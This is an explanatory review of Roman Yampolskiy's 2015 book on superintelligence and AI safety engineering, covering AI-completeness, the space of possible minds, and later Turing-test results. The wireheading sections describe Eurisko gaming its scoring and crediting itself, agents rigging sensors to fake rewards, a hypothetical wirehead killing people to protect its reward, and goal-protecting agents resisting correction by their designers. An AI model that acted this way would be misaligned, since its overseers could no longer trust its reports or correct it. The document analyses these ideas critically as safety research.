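# Roman Yampolskiy's Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach (2015)

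## How the book came about and what it contains

*Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* is a short technical book by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. It is about AI that surpasses people and what engineers would have to do to keep such AI safe. Chapman & Hall/CRC Press published it in June 2015 with a copyright date of 2016. Yampolskiy meant it as a founding text for a discipline he calls AI safety engineering, which would build AI systems that their makers can show to be safe. The abstract in the university's repository lists the intended readers as AI researchers and students, computer security researchers, futurists and philosophers. That is a broad audience for a 228-page book that relies heavily in places on the theory of computational complexity.

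### A security researcher's route into AI

Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security. His doctoral dissertation at the University at Buffalo, *Intrusion detection using spatial information and behavioral biometrics* (2008), is about detecting intruders by their behaviour. Behavioural biometrics identifies people by their habits instead of by a fingerprint or a face. In a related paper, *Human computer interaction based intrusion detection*, Yampolskiy reported experiments that identified online game players by their strategies. A sudden change in strategy means that someone else is probably using the account.

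In the dissertation, Yampolskiy also studied artificial behaviour profiles that attackers could use to fool such a system. He designed a CAPTCHA (a test that people pass easily and programs fail) to keep bots out of online poker, so he was already working on telling people from machines before he wrote about superintelligence. He joined Louisville in 2008 and founded a cybersecurity laboratory there.

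Yampolskiy's security training shows in the book's habit of asking how a system fails before asking how it helps. His blog post *Artificial Superintelligence* (April 2015) places AI safety engineering "at the intersection of computer security and AI". He also had a practical motive. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he argued that mainstream scientists would probably accept research on restricting AI, because neighbouring fields such as network security and encryption were "well funded and highly publishable". Chapters 1, 2 and 9, however, owe more to theoretical computer science than to security.

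### The terms the book relies on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all of those tasks.

Many writers expect one to lead to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and each improved version designs the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes this from simpler things that software already does. A computer virus may rewrite its code merely to look different to a scanner. Other programs tune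 themselves, but only up to a limit. For example, if a programmer applies a program that speeds up other programs to its own code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the next and soon nothing. A recursively self-improving system would have to keep improving its ability to improve itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but adding more memory would not. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

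Machine ethics is the project of building machines that make moral decisions. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are its best-known precursor. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) looked for a theory of value that could guide a machine through an intelligence explosion, and recommended theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions. Yampolskiy opposes the whole project and calls it "a wrong approach" in the subtitle of his paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*.

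Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that reliably benefits people by design. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote mostly outside universities, proposed giving part of the design work to a specialised AI that would study human nature and work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

### A small field

Few academics worked on this between 2011 and 2015. In 2012 Yampolskiy complained that "a few devoted enthusiasts" had long carried on the discussion in forums, blogs and personal websites, and he called for it to join mainstream science. Mainstream researchers had doubts, and he quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

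In February 2015 Yampolskiy posted his Google Scholar record, which showed 844 citations in total, with an article in the *International Journal of Biometrics* at the top. Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in a philosophy journal in 2013, had nine citations. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a long survey of proposed remedies, appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*.

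The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) led people to take the subject more seriously. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) wrote that the topic had until then been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Yampolskiy's book came out a year after the subject became respectable, but he had planned it before then.

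### From crowdfunding to print

On 2 June 2013 Yampolskiy wrote to extropy-chat, a futurist mailing list, that he had started the book. His message, *New Book on Artificial Superintelligence* (2013), linked to an Indiegogo crowdfunding page and gave a tentative list of ten chapters. He also wrote that many researchers expect human-level AI within the next 20 to 200 years, repeating a sentence from the 2012 paper that also appears, slightly altered, in the published book's description.

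O'Reilly, which sells the electronic edition, dates the release to June 2015 and lists ten chapters. Nine come from the 2013 plan, in the same order and under nearly the same titles. Yampolskiy dropped the planned opening chapter, "Introduction to Artificial Superintelligence", so the book begins, after a preface, with a formal theory of AI-completeness. The added chapter, the ninth, is based on his 2011 paper *Efficiency Theory*.

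Much of the rest had also appeared before. Chapter 2 is based on *The Universe of Minds*, a paper from October 2014. *From Seed AI* went online in February 2015, four months before the book, and has the same main section headings as chapter 5.

| Chapter | Subject | Matching paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-Completeness | A formal standard for human-level AI | "Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness" (2013) |
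| 2. The Space of Mind Designs | The range of possible minds, which Yampolskiy argues is infinite | *The Universe of Minds* (2014) |
| 3. How to Prove You Invented Superintelligence | Proving possession of such a system without giving away its workings | "AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs" (2012) |
| 4. Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines | AI that tampers with its own reward | "Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents" (2014) |
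| 5. On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving Systems | What might stop self-improvement | *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity* (2015) |
| 6. Singularity Paradox | Why a brilliant machine might misread a simple order, with a survey of remedies | *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012) |
| 7. Superintelligence Safety Engineering | The case for safety engineering over machine ethics | *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2012) |
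| 8. Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem | Whether people can keep a superintelligence shut in and still make use of it | "Leakproofing the Singularity" (2012) |
| 9. Efficiency Theory | A common definition for information, computation and intelligence | *Efficiency Theory* (2011) |
| 10. Controlling the Impact of Future Superintelligence | Yampolskiy's reasons for writing, and whether people can avoid the problem | |

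### Limits of self-improvement

Chapter 5 covers what could stall recursive self-improvement. In the matching paper, Yampolskiy lists physical obstacles, such as the speed of light and the energy that computation needs, and logical ones, which he thinks may be worse. Rice's theorem rules out any general test for whether a program has a property such as high intelligence, so an AI that searched blindly through possible successors could not reliably pick out the intelligent ones. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving its own soundness. An AI would therefore struggle to prove that a successor that reasons the same way will keep the original goal. Yampolskiy's own worry is that errors will build up. A bug that does no visible harm is hard to catch, and it passes to the next version and combines with others until the system misjudges its successors or breaks down.

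He also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that supposedly cannot solve problem X rewrites itself and then solves X, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve X all along, which is a contradiction. This seems to prove too much, since at best it shows that a program cannot, by itself, add to the problems it would eventually solve with unlimited time. It does not rule out a program making itself a thousand times faster, and because chapter 9 defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, such a program may well have become more intelligent. Yampolskiy does not rely on the proof either. He leaves the question open, and adds that the physical limits are probably so far above human ability that a process that eventually stops would still look like superintelligence to people. That gives little reason to hope the limits will keep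 AI safe.

The "RSI Convergence Theorem" section of the same paper contains a thought experiment but no proof. Yampolskiy suggests that self-improving systems with different origins would end up with the same design. Each would reach the maximum possible intelligence, then cut its code down to the smallest program with that ability in order to run faster. He concedes that this fails if intelligence has no maximum, or if several equally small programs reach it. The link between size and speed is also doubtful, since the shortest program for a task is often very slow.

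### The singularity paradox

The paradox of chapter 6 is that people fear superintelligent machines will be, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "too dumb to possess commonsense". A machine told to make all people happy might kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy, or order surgery to fix a permanent smile on every face. "Paradox" may be the wrong word, because Bostrom argues, in Brundage's summary, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine could understand exactly what people meant and still have no reason to do it.

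Most of the chapter reviews remedies, which Yampolskiy sorts into five groups in the 2012 paper:

- Preventing development. He expects bans to fail, because no world government exists to enforce them.
- Restricting deployment. This might buy time, and nobody has proved it impossible.
- Bringing machines into human society through law, economics or upbringing. He finds this anthropomorphic, and expects even a slightly intelligent machine to discover the loopholes.
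- Building good behaviour into the machine. He dismisses fixed rules, but thinks Friendly AI "very likely to work if implemented correctly". Nobody knows how to implement it.
- A mixed group of indirect solutions, including brain implants and copying human minds into computers. He calls these feasible, but fears that people would lose their humanity in the course of defending it.

The survey's breadth is useful but sometimes excessive. Yampolskiy's list of reasons why machines might need people includes experiments that supposedly showed human consciousness affecting random number generators, and he does not question them.

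### Efficiency theory

Chapter 9 is only loosely connected to the rest of the book. Yampolskiy defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, the method of trying every possible answer. He defines knowledge as information in a form that takes little work to use. For example, two large prime numbers written out in full are knowledge. Their product contains the same information, but factoring it to recover the primes can take an enormous amount of computing. He also proposes ranking algorithms by the intelligence needed to invent them, which might predict the order of future discoveries. Nobody can compute that ranking at present, so he suggests using the number of papers on a problem as a rough substitute.

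Most computer scientists believe that a large family of hard problems has no efficient exact algorithm (the conjecture that P does not equal NP). Yampolskiy argues that if they are right, intelligence has an upper limit, because even a superintelligence could not find such an algorithm. The paper contains definitions but no theorems, and the definitions are not always consistent. A table of opposites lists knowledge as efficient and randomness as inefficient, yet Yampolskiy concludes that perfect knowledge and perfect randomness are the same thing, reasoning that a message in its most compressed form is a random string.

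## AI-completeness and the space of possible minds

AI researchers have long called a problem "AI-complete" when they think solving it would take human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s. People mostly use it informally, to say that something is very hard, according to *AI-Complete*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R. In chapter 1 Yampolskiy tries to define it exactly, because he wanted the theory to do for AI what NP-completeness had done for computer science. He had already set out the argument in a 2012 conference paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, and again in *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2013), which has almost the same abstract and matches the chapter.

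### The analogy with NP-completeness

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm runs in "polynomial time", which theorists count as efficient, if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer. One example is whether a driver can visit fifty given cities in under 5,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route takes only some addition, but nobody knows a method that finds such routes quickly on every map.

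A reduction translates one problem into another. If a polynomial-time algorithm turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, then anyone who can solve B quickly can also solve A quickly. B is therefore at least as hard as A.

An NP-complete problem belongs to NP, and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Once theorists had a first NP-complete problem, they could prove that other problems in NP were also NP-complete by reducing the first problem to them, as Richard Karp did for 21 problems in 1972. Yampolskiy wanted to do something similar for AI, starting with a first AI-complete problem and reducing it to others.

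### The Human Oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers a certain kind of question by unspecified means. Yampolskiy's Human Oracle takes in a string of text or binary data and returns another string. One version, HumanBest, can do anything that at least one human mind can do. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds as their number goes to infinity.

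Yampolskiy lets the oracle use a computer only to convert formats. For instance, a program may play a video that arrives as raw binary, which no person could read directly. With any more help, the oracle would have a computer's abilities as well as a person's.

An "AI problem" is then any problem that the Human Oracle can solve, and the definitions follow:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it.
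- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People need not be able to solve every case of it.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

Luis von Ahn and colleagues had attempted a similar definition in 2003, under which a problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that finding one that does would be difficult. Yampolskiy objects that this makes hardness a matter of "democratic consensus". His own definitions depend on the oracle rather than on anyone's opinion.

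### From the Turing test to programming

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. It is an AI problem because it requires human-like performance, which the Human Oracle has by definition. Any other AI problem can be converted into a Turing test by having the judge pose it as a question and expect the oracle's answer. A machine that always gave the same answers as the oracle could therefore solve every AI problem.

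He then reduces the Turing test to question answering. With an oracle that answered questions as well as people do, a program could turn each of the judge's remarks into a question and send back the oracle's answer. This works only if a question can refer to earlier ones. Yampolskiy thought machines could already handle stand-alone questions and pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

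Question answering reduces in turn to speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can read each written question aloud. "Understanding" must include giving a sensible reply here, since even perfect transcription would not answer the question.

Chess is not AI-complete because a chessboard holds too little information. A Turing test question can be about anything and run to any length, so nobody can encode it as a starting position on 64 squares. This fits the history of chess programs, which came to beat every human champion without becoming able to do much else.

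Programming, in Yampolskiy's sense, means taking a description in ordinary language and producing code that meets all its requirements, including the unstated ones. A program with access to a programming oracle could pass the Turing test by asking the oracle, at each turn, for code that answers the judge's last remark as an average person would. Programming is therefore AI-hard. Yampolskiy doesn't call it AI-complete, because people can't solve every case of it. His example was writing a program that passes the Turing test, which people were not known to be able to do. People have since written programs that pass at least a short version of the test, so the argument needs a different example, such as writing a program that decides whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

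He also wrote in 2012 that no program could do programming outside "strictly restricted domains", a claim that has dated badly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its new models helped its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on one set of programming tasks and 49.1% on another, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model still fails many tasks, but it is no longer limited to narrow domains.

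### Problems with the definitions

Yampolskiy stipulates the Human Oracle, but nobody has built one or specified what it would return for a given input, so claims about it are hard to check. The Turing test is AI-complete almost by definition, because the oracle does whatever people do, which is what passing the test requires. The first proof of NP-completeness had to establish much more, namely how to write out the steps of any checking procedure as a single logical formula.

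The definitions as written also don't separate hard problems from easy ones. They rely on polynomial time, which describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, but a person can read only so much in a lifetime. If the oracle has the same limit, it can handle only finitely many inputs, and a computer could in principle look up every answer in a table. The table would be too large to build, but looking up answers in it would count as a polynomial-time algorithm. Every AI problem would then reduce to every other, and chess would be AI-complete after all. The informal idea of AI-completeness survives this objection.

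The two versions of the oracle create another problem. To pass for an ordinary person, a machine has to imitate HumanAverage, and if the judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, the convincing reply is "no idea". Passing a short chat with a member of the public would not show that a machine had all the skills in HumanBest. For that, the test would have to require the machine to match everything humanity can do, and the judge would need unlimited time and the ability to recognise a wrong answer on any subject.

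### What happened when language models took the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran an easy version of the Turing test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

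Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, moved to the harder version that Turing described, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must pick out the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, far more often than they picked the actual person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of its games and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. ELIZA's low score suggests that the judges weren't just guessing.

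Both language models did this well only when the researchers told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36%. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who decided that a partner was human because of something the partner didn't know were usually right. A machine can therefore do better by hiding what it knows, whereas in Yampolskiy's reduction it has to answer every question that people can. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert judges or rewards for accuracy might make the test more demanding.

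AI passed this test without gaining the rest of human ability. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including product designs, architectural plans and animated videos. Each project came with a brief and a professional's finished work, which had taken a median of about 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, seven months after the Turing test result.

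The score has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even the best of these models fails on more than half of the projects. But a specialist did each project, and no single person could do them all, so the index is much closer to HumanBest than to HumanAverage. An ordinary person would probably score well below 41.3%.

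The unevenness of the models' abilities may matter more than the total. The Center for AI Safety found that models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

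Yampolskiy's reductions concern perfect solvers, so none of this refutes them. But people who call a problem AI-complete usually mean that progress on it would bring progress on everything else, and language models have not developed that way.

### Minds as integers

In chapter 2 Yampolskiy turns from human abilities to minds that may be nothing like ours. In the matching paper, *The Universe of Minds*, he describes a mind as a running intelligence with some knowledge of its surroundings. He argues that if minds are entirely physical, then accurate software copies of human and animal minds are possible, and one can treat every mind as a program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which is also a whole number, so each mind has its own number, although the number does nothing until a machine runs the program.

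Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. A copy of it can be changed to favour N+1, a copy of that copy to favour N+2, and so on forever. If one different fact is enough to make a different mind, the process never runs out of new minds. Minds are also countable, because each one corresponds to a whole number. This means they could be listed as first, second, third and so on, and the list would eventually reach any given mind.

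The proof is valid if one accepts its premise, but the premise counts even trivial differences as making two minds distinct. By this standard a person becomes a different mind with every new fact, as Yampolskiy notes. Minds that differ only in their favourite number add little variety, even if the series is endless. They may not all be physically possible either, since longer numbers need more memory. Yampolskiy writes that the physical limits of computation may determine the largest mind anybody could run. If so, the number of minds that could ever exist is finite, though enormous.

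Yampolskiy also gives a procedure for generating every mind. It goes through the whole numbers in order, checks whether each one encodes a mind, and keeps those that do. He concludes that minds are in theory immortal, since anyone with enough computing power could regenerate a lost one. A list of all possible strings of letters would likewise contain every lost novel, but nobody could tell which strings were the lost novels.

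The check fails because Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general test for whether a program is a mind. It also rules out the test for intelligent successors that would be useful to a self-improving AI in chapter 5. The theorem applies to any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. It follows from Turing's result that no general method can determine whether a program will stop, which is known as the halting problem.

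A perfect mind detector cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, starts behaving as a mind. The new program is a mind only if P stops, so the detector could be used to determine whether P stops.

Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check, which would keep the procedure moving but make it miss some minds. In his second proof that there are infinitely many possible minds, he imagines minds that pause after every step, the first for one nanosecond, the second for two, and so on. Any fixed time limit would miss all but the fastest of these. Going back over the list with ever longer limits would help only if recognising a mind always takes a finite time.

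### Minds that people could not understand

A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and other minds could have far more. Yampolskiy infers from the pigeonhole principle that people could never fully understand some of these minds. The principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share a hole. Likewise, a person who tried to match each state of a bigger mind to a state of their own would have to treat some different states as the same.

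This standard for "fully" is too strict. A counter with enough digits has more states than a human brain, yet a child can understand how it works. People usually understand things by finding a rule that covers many cases rather than storing each case. Yampolskiy gives a better definition elsewhere in the paper, that one mind understands what another does if it can accurately predict the other's output. People may well fail to predict a superintelligence, but the number of its states doesn't prove that they will.

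The paper also surveys earlier attempts to classify minds. J. Storrs Hall classifies AI at different stages of development by comparing its abilities with people's. A "diahuman" AI matches people in some areas without being generally intelligent, a description that fits models that write software but can't transcribe music fairly well. An "allohuman" AI is as capable as people but in different areas, and a "hyperhuman" AI is far beyond them. Ben Goertzel classifies minds mainly by their bodies. A mind might control a single robot or a changing number of them, and a "mindplex" is a group of cooperating units that are each minds themselves.

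Yampolskiy proposes a new field, "intellectology", to study the space of possible minds. Its researchers would classify these minds, look for the lower and upper limits of intelligence, and find ways to measure it that don't favour people. AI would become one of its branches. Yampolskiy has used the name since. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) used the numbered list of minds to ask which activities each mind could enjoy, and could not prove that the supply of fun is infinite.

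### Are most possible minds dangerous?

Yampolskiy expects intellectology to show the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of people. Ziesche and Yampolskiy conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones.

To say that most minds are inhuman, one has to decide how much weight each mind gets, and the paper doesn't specify this. The set of minds is infinite, and proportions in an infinite set can change with the order of its members. In the usual order every second whole number is even, but the same numbers can be rearranged so that only every tenth is. The favourite-number argument also applies to pleasant minds, so if one program thinks like a kind and sensible person, there are infinitely many such programs.

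The claim is still plausible in a looser sense. A process that took no account of human nature would be unlikely to produce a mind with human motives.

But engineers don't pick minds at random, because they train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which pushes the models at least towards human ways of talking. It is less clear how reassuring this is. A page of instructions doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person, so a human manner is weak evidence of human goals. Developers also select for what they can test, and it is much easier to test whether code runs than to test what a system would do with power.

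The danger therefore depends on which minds training tends to produce, and we can't determine that by counting the possible minds. Yampolskiy seems to recognize this, since he lists how design choices affect the distribution of minds as an open question in intellectology. Without an answer, the size of the space is a good reason not to assume that a machine will share human values, and it helps explain why he wants developers to prove safety in advance. But it doesn't show that the machines they build will be hostile or indifferent.

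### Proving it without revealing it

Chapter 3 is about how an inventor could get credit for building a superintelligence without giving the system away. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that she knows something, such as the proof of a theorem, while revealing nothing else about it. She hides the pieces of the proof, the other person picks one at random for her to uncover, and each success makes it less likely that she is bluffing. *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) borrows the random checks. The inventor's system might describe 100 billion images in two minutes, which all of humanity together could not do, and human graders would inspect a random sample. The resemblance to a zero-knowledge proof is loose, because the answers reveal a good deal about what the system can do. The example is also dated, since ordinary AI models can now describe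 images, and describing so many this quickly might show only that the inventor has a lot of computers.

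## Wireheading and the case for AI safety engineering

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small, pleasurable shock. The rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, ignored food, water and sleep to keep pressing it, and died early. AI researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" from such experiments to mean obtaining reward by tampering with the reward system or its inputs instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the paper that matches chapter 4, Yampolskiy gives human examples such as cheating in exams and forging money, which lets the forger get money without producing anything of value.

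### Eurisko

The paper's only two examples of wireheading by a machine come from one program, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko used rules of thumb to look for discoveries in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and it could rewrite both these rules and the standards by which it judged them. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found it idle in the morning. It had changed its standards to value "making no errors at all" as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

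In the other case, a new rule quickly reached a score of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that the rule "had learned how to cheat". But this took no insight. Eurisko repeatedly altered its rules and kept those that scored well, so a rule that raised its own score was bound to survive. Neither case shows what a machine would do if it could foresee the results of changing its own goals, and most of the debate is about such machines.

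### Changing the goal or faking the evidence

Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for each chess game it wins. It could rewrite its utility function so that every position counts as a win, or leave the function alone and rig its sensors to report wins that never happened. Yampolskiy calls both wireheading, and the sensor version "indirect" wireheading. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses the term only for tampering with rewards or evidence, and treats a change of goals as a separate problem.

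A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise the reward signal it receives, so it makes no mistake when it rigs a sensor to deliver the maximum. An agent whose goal concerns the actual position on the chessboard gains nothing from a false report.

Lenat lost a night of computing when Eurisko sat idle. Yampolskiy expects a more capable wirehead to be dangerous, because it would have reason to protect its supply of reward. It might kill people who could interrupt the supply, or convert all the matter it could reach into memory to store a larger score.

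### Protecting the reward

Lenat stopped the self-crediting rule by putting a small amount of code where the rest of Eurisko couldn't modify it. Yampolskiy thinks a hidden or hardwired reward function would probably work for any system below human level. He expects a superintelligence to break the protection or get somebody else to break it. He also considers a reward function that the agent may edit but that resets after a short time. The agent could bypass the reset by making repeated temporary edits.

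Another option is for the agent to learn what to value. Daniel Dewey proposed giving it a large pool of possible utility functions and letting it infer from observation which are most likely to be right. Yampolskiy objects that it might learn to value the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add that such an agent may have an incentive to tamper with the evidence so that it points to a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

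Everitt and Hutter also propose allowing the agent only those actions for which two predictions of its reward agree. If a chess agent considers rigging its sensor, it can predict that it will almost certainly observe a reward of 1, but its beliefs about which positions really are wins give the resulting board a much lower chance of earning that reward. The rule therefore excludes the rigging, and they prove that it removes the incentive to wirehead. Their model covers an agent that acts once, and they leave open how to give a real agent beliefs that make the two predictions agree whenever its sensors are accurate.

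### Why a rational agent might refuse

Yampolskiy's main opponents think a sufficiently intelligent agent would need no such protection. Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which keeps count in its memory. It could increase the counter directly, but if it understands what winning is, it will predict that a version of itself that did this would win fewer games, and it judges that prediction by its current goal. Yudkowsky made the same point with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people killed and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them.

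Bill Hibbard turned the argument into a mathematical proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement, and it never chooses to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues later proved a more general result, which shows that the argument holds only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges those effects by its present goals. If it judges the future by whatever goals it will have then, it will switch to a goal that anything satisfies. If it doesn't foresee the effects, it has no reason to avoid harmful changes and may make one by accident.

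However, an agent that protects its goals will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in them. The proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best action and knows exactly what each modification would do, and Yampolskiy challenges that assumption in his reply.

### The 99% argument

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a real agent would have to work out a pill's effects, and Yampolskiy argues that it could never do this perfectly. He supposes that an agent judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which he considers superhuman. The chance of getting 100 such decisions in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 1,000 it is about 0.004%. He concludes that a superintelligence, which would make trillions of decisions per second, "will go astray as soon as it is turned on".

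This goes well beyond what the argument supports. The trillions include decisions of every kind, and choosing a chess move is not a decision to modify oneself. An agent that considered one modification a day would still have a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 days. That is a poor safety record, but the slow pace would give people time to inspect each change. The distinction between self-modification and other decisions isn't perfectly sharp, since an agent can also alter itself by accident, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

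If the agent wrongly rejects a harmless improvement, the error is safe because its goals stay the same. The agent could therefore make fewer dangerous errors, but more harmless ones, by refusing every change it is unsure about.

Multiplying 0.99 by itself also assumes that the errors are independent. If they all came from one hidden flaw, 99% accuracy might mean that 99 such agents in 100 never go wrong and the remaining one always does. Independent checks would help too. If a change had to pass twelve of them, each 99% reliable, before an agent adopted it, a harmful change would get through once in 10^24 attempts. Even at a trillion harmful proposals per second, that is about 0.00003 mistakes a year. But one mind is unlikely to have twelve independent ways of checking itself, because the same blind spot could affect them all.

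Accuracy may change as the agent modifies itself. If the risk of error starts at 1% and halves with every modification, the total risk never exceeds 2%. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1% divided by the number of modifications so far, the agent will go wrong eventually, but it has about a 75% chance of getting through the first trillion modifications. Accuracy could also get worse, since Yampolskiy and Fox expect design errors to multiply as a system becomes more complex.

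A weaker version of the argument still holds. An agent that adopts the wrong goal by mistake will defend it for the same reason it would have defended the old one. So one error may be permanent, and an error rate that never falls towards zero will eventually produce one. Rationality alone therefore can't guarantee that an agent will keep its original goal, although we can't tell from this argument whether the failure would take a microsecond or a million years.

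Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) provide the best test of the idea in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, although they were not replying to Yampolskiy. They extended the model of Everitt and colleagues to imperfect agents and found that how much harm self-modification could do depends on the kind of imperfection. If an agent's beliefs or utility function are slightly wrong, being able to modify itself does not add to its losses. It keeps choosing what is best according to its almost correct beliefs and utility function, so its errors don't build up.

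Errors of choice can grow exponentially. Suppose the agent's initial choice falls short of the best available by at most ε, and it values each step's reward at γ times the previous step's, where γ is less than 1. By step t, self-modification may have reduced the value still to come by as much as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ), because the agent discounted distant losses when it made the choice. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the maximum total value is 100, and the agent may accept a change that destroys all of it a little over 900 steps later, since that counts as a loss of only 0.01 at the start.

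Misjudging a pill seems closer to an error of choice than to a false belief about the world, because in the model the agent knows which new policy it is selecting. If so, the result supports Yampolskiy's worry. But it is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will perform this badly. They also leave out any way for people to correct the agent.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) thinks that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair point about very bad models, but a capable agent with a small flaw is more worrying, since it might avoid the obvious accidents and still end up with a different goal.

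### Perverse instantiation

A machine can also do harm with its goal and sensors intact. Perverse instantiation means satisfying the literal wording of a goal in a way that the person who set it would reject. Yampolskiy's example is again the order to "make all people happy", which a superintelligence could also carry out by lobotomising everybody or drugging them daily. A person would know that the order meant things like health and loving relationships, but the machine might choose the method that takes the least computation.

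More careful wording helps little. Yampolskiy quotes an online project that tried to write a safe wish for immortality. The wish specifies how fast the body must heal and which standard defines a year, yet the project still published a long list of corrections. He suggests developing a language free of vagueness, but admits that the chance of a critical error rises as a wish becomes more formal.

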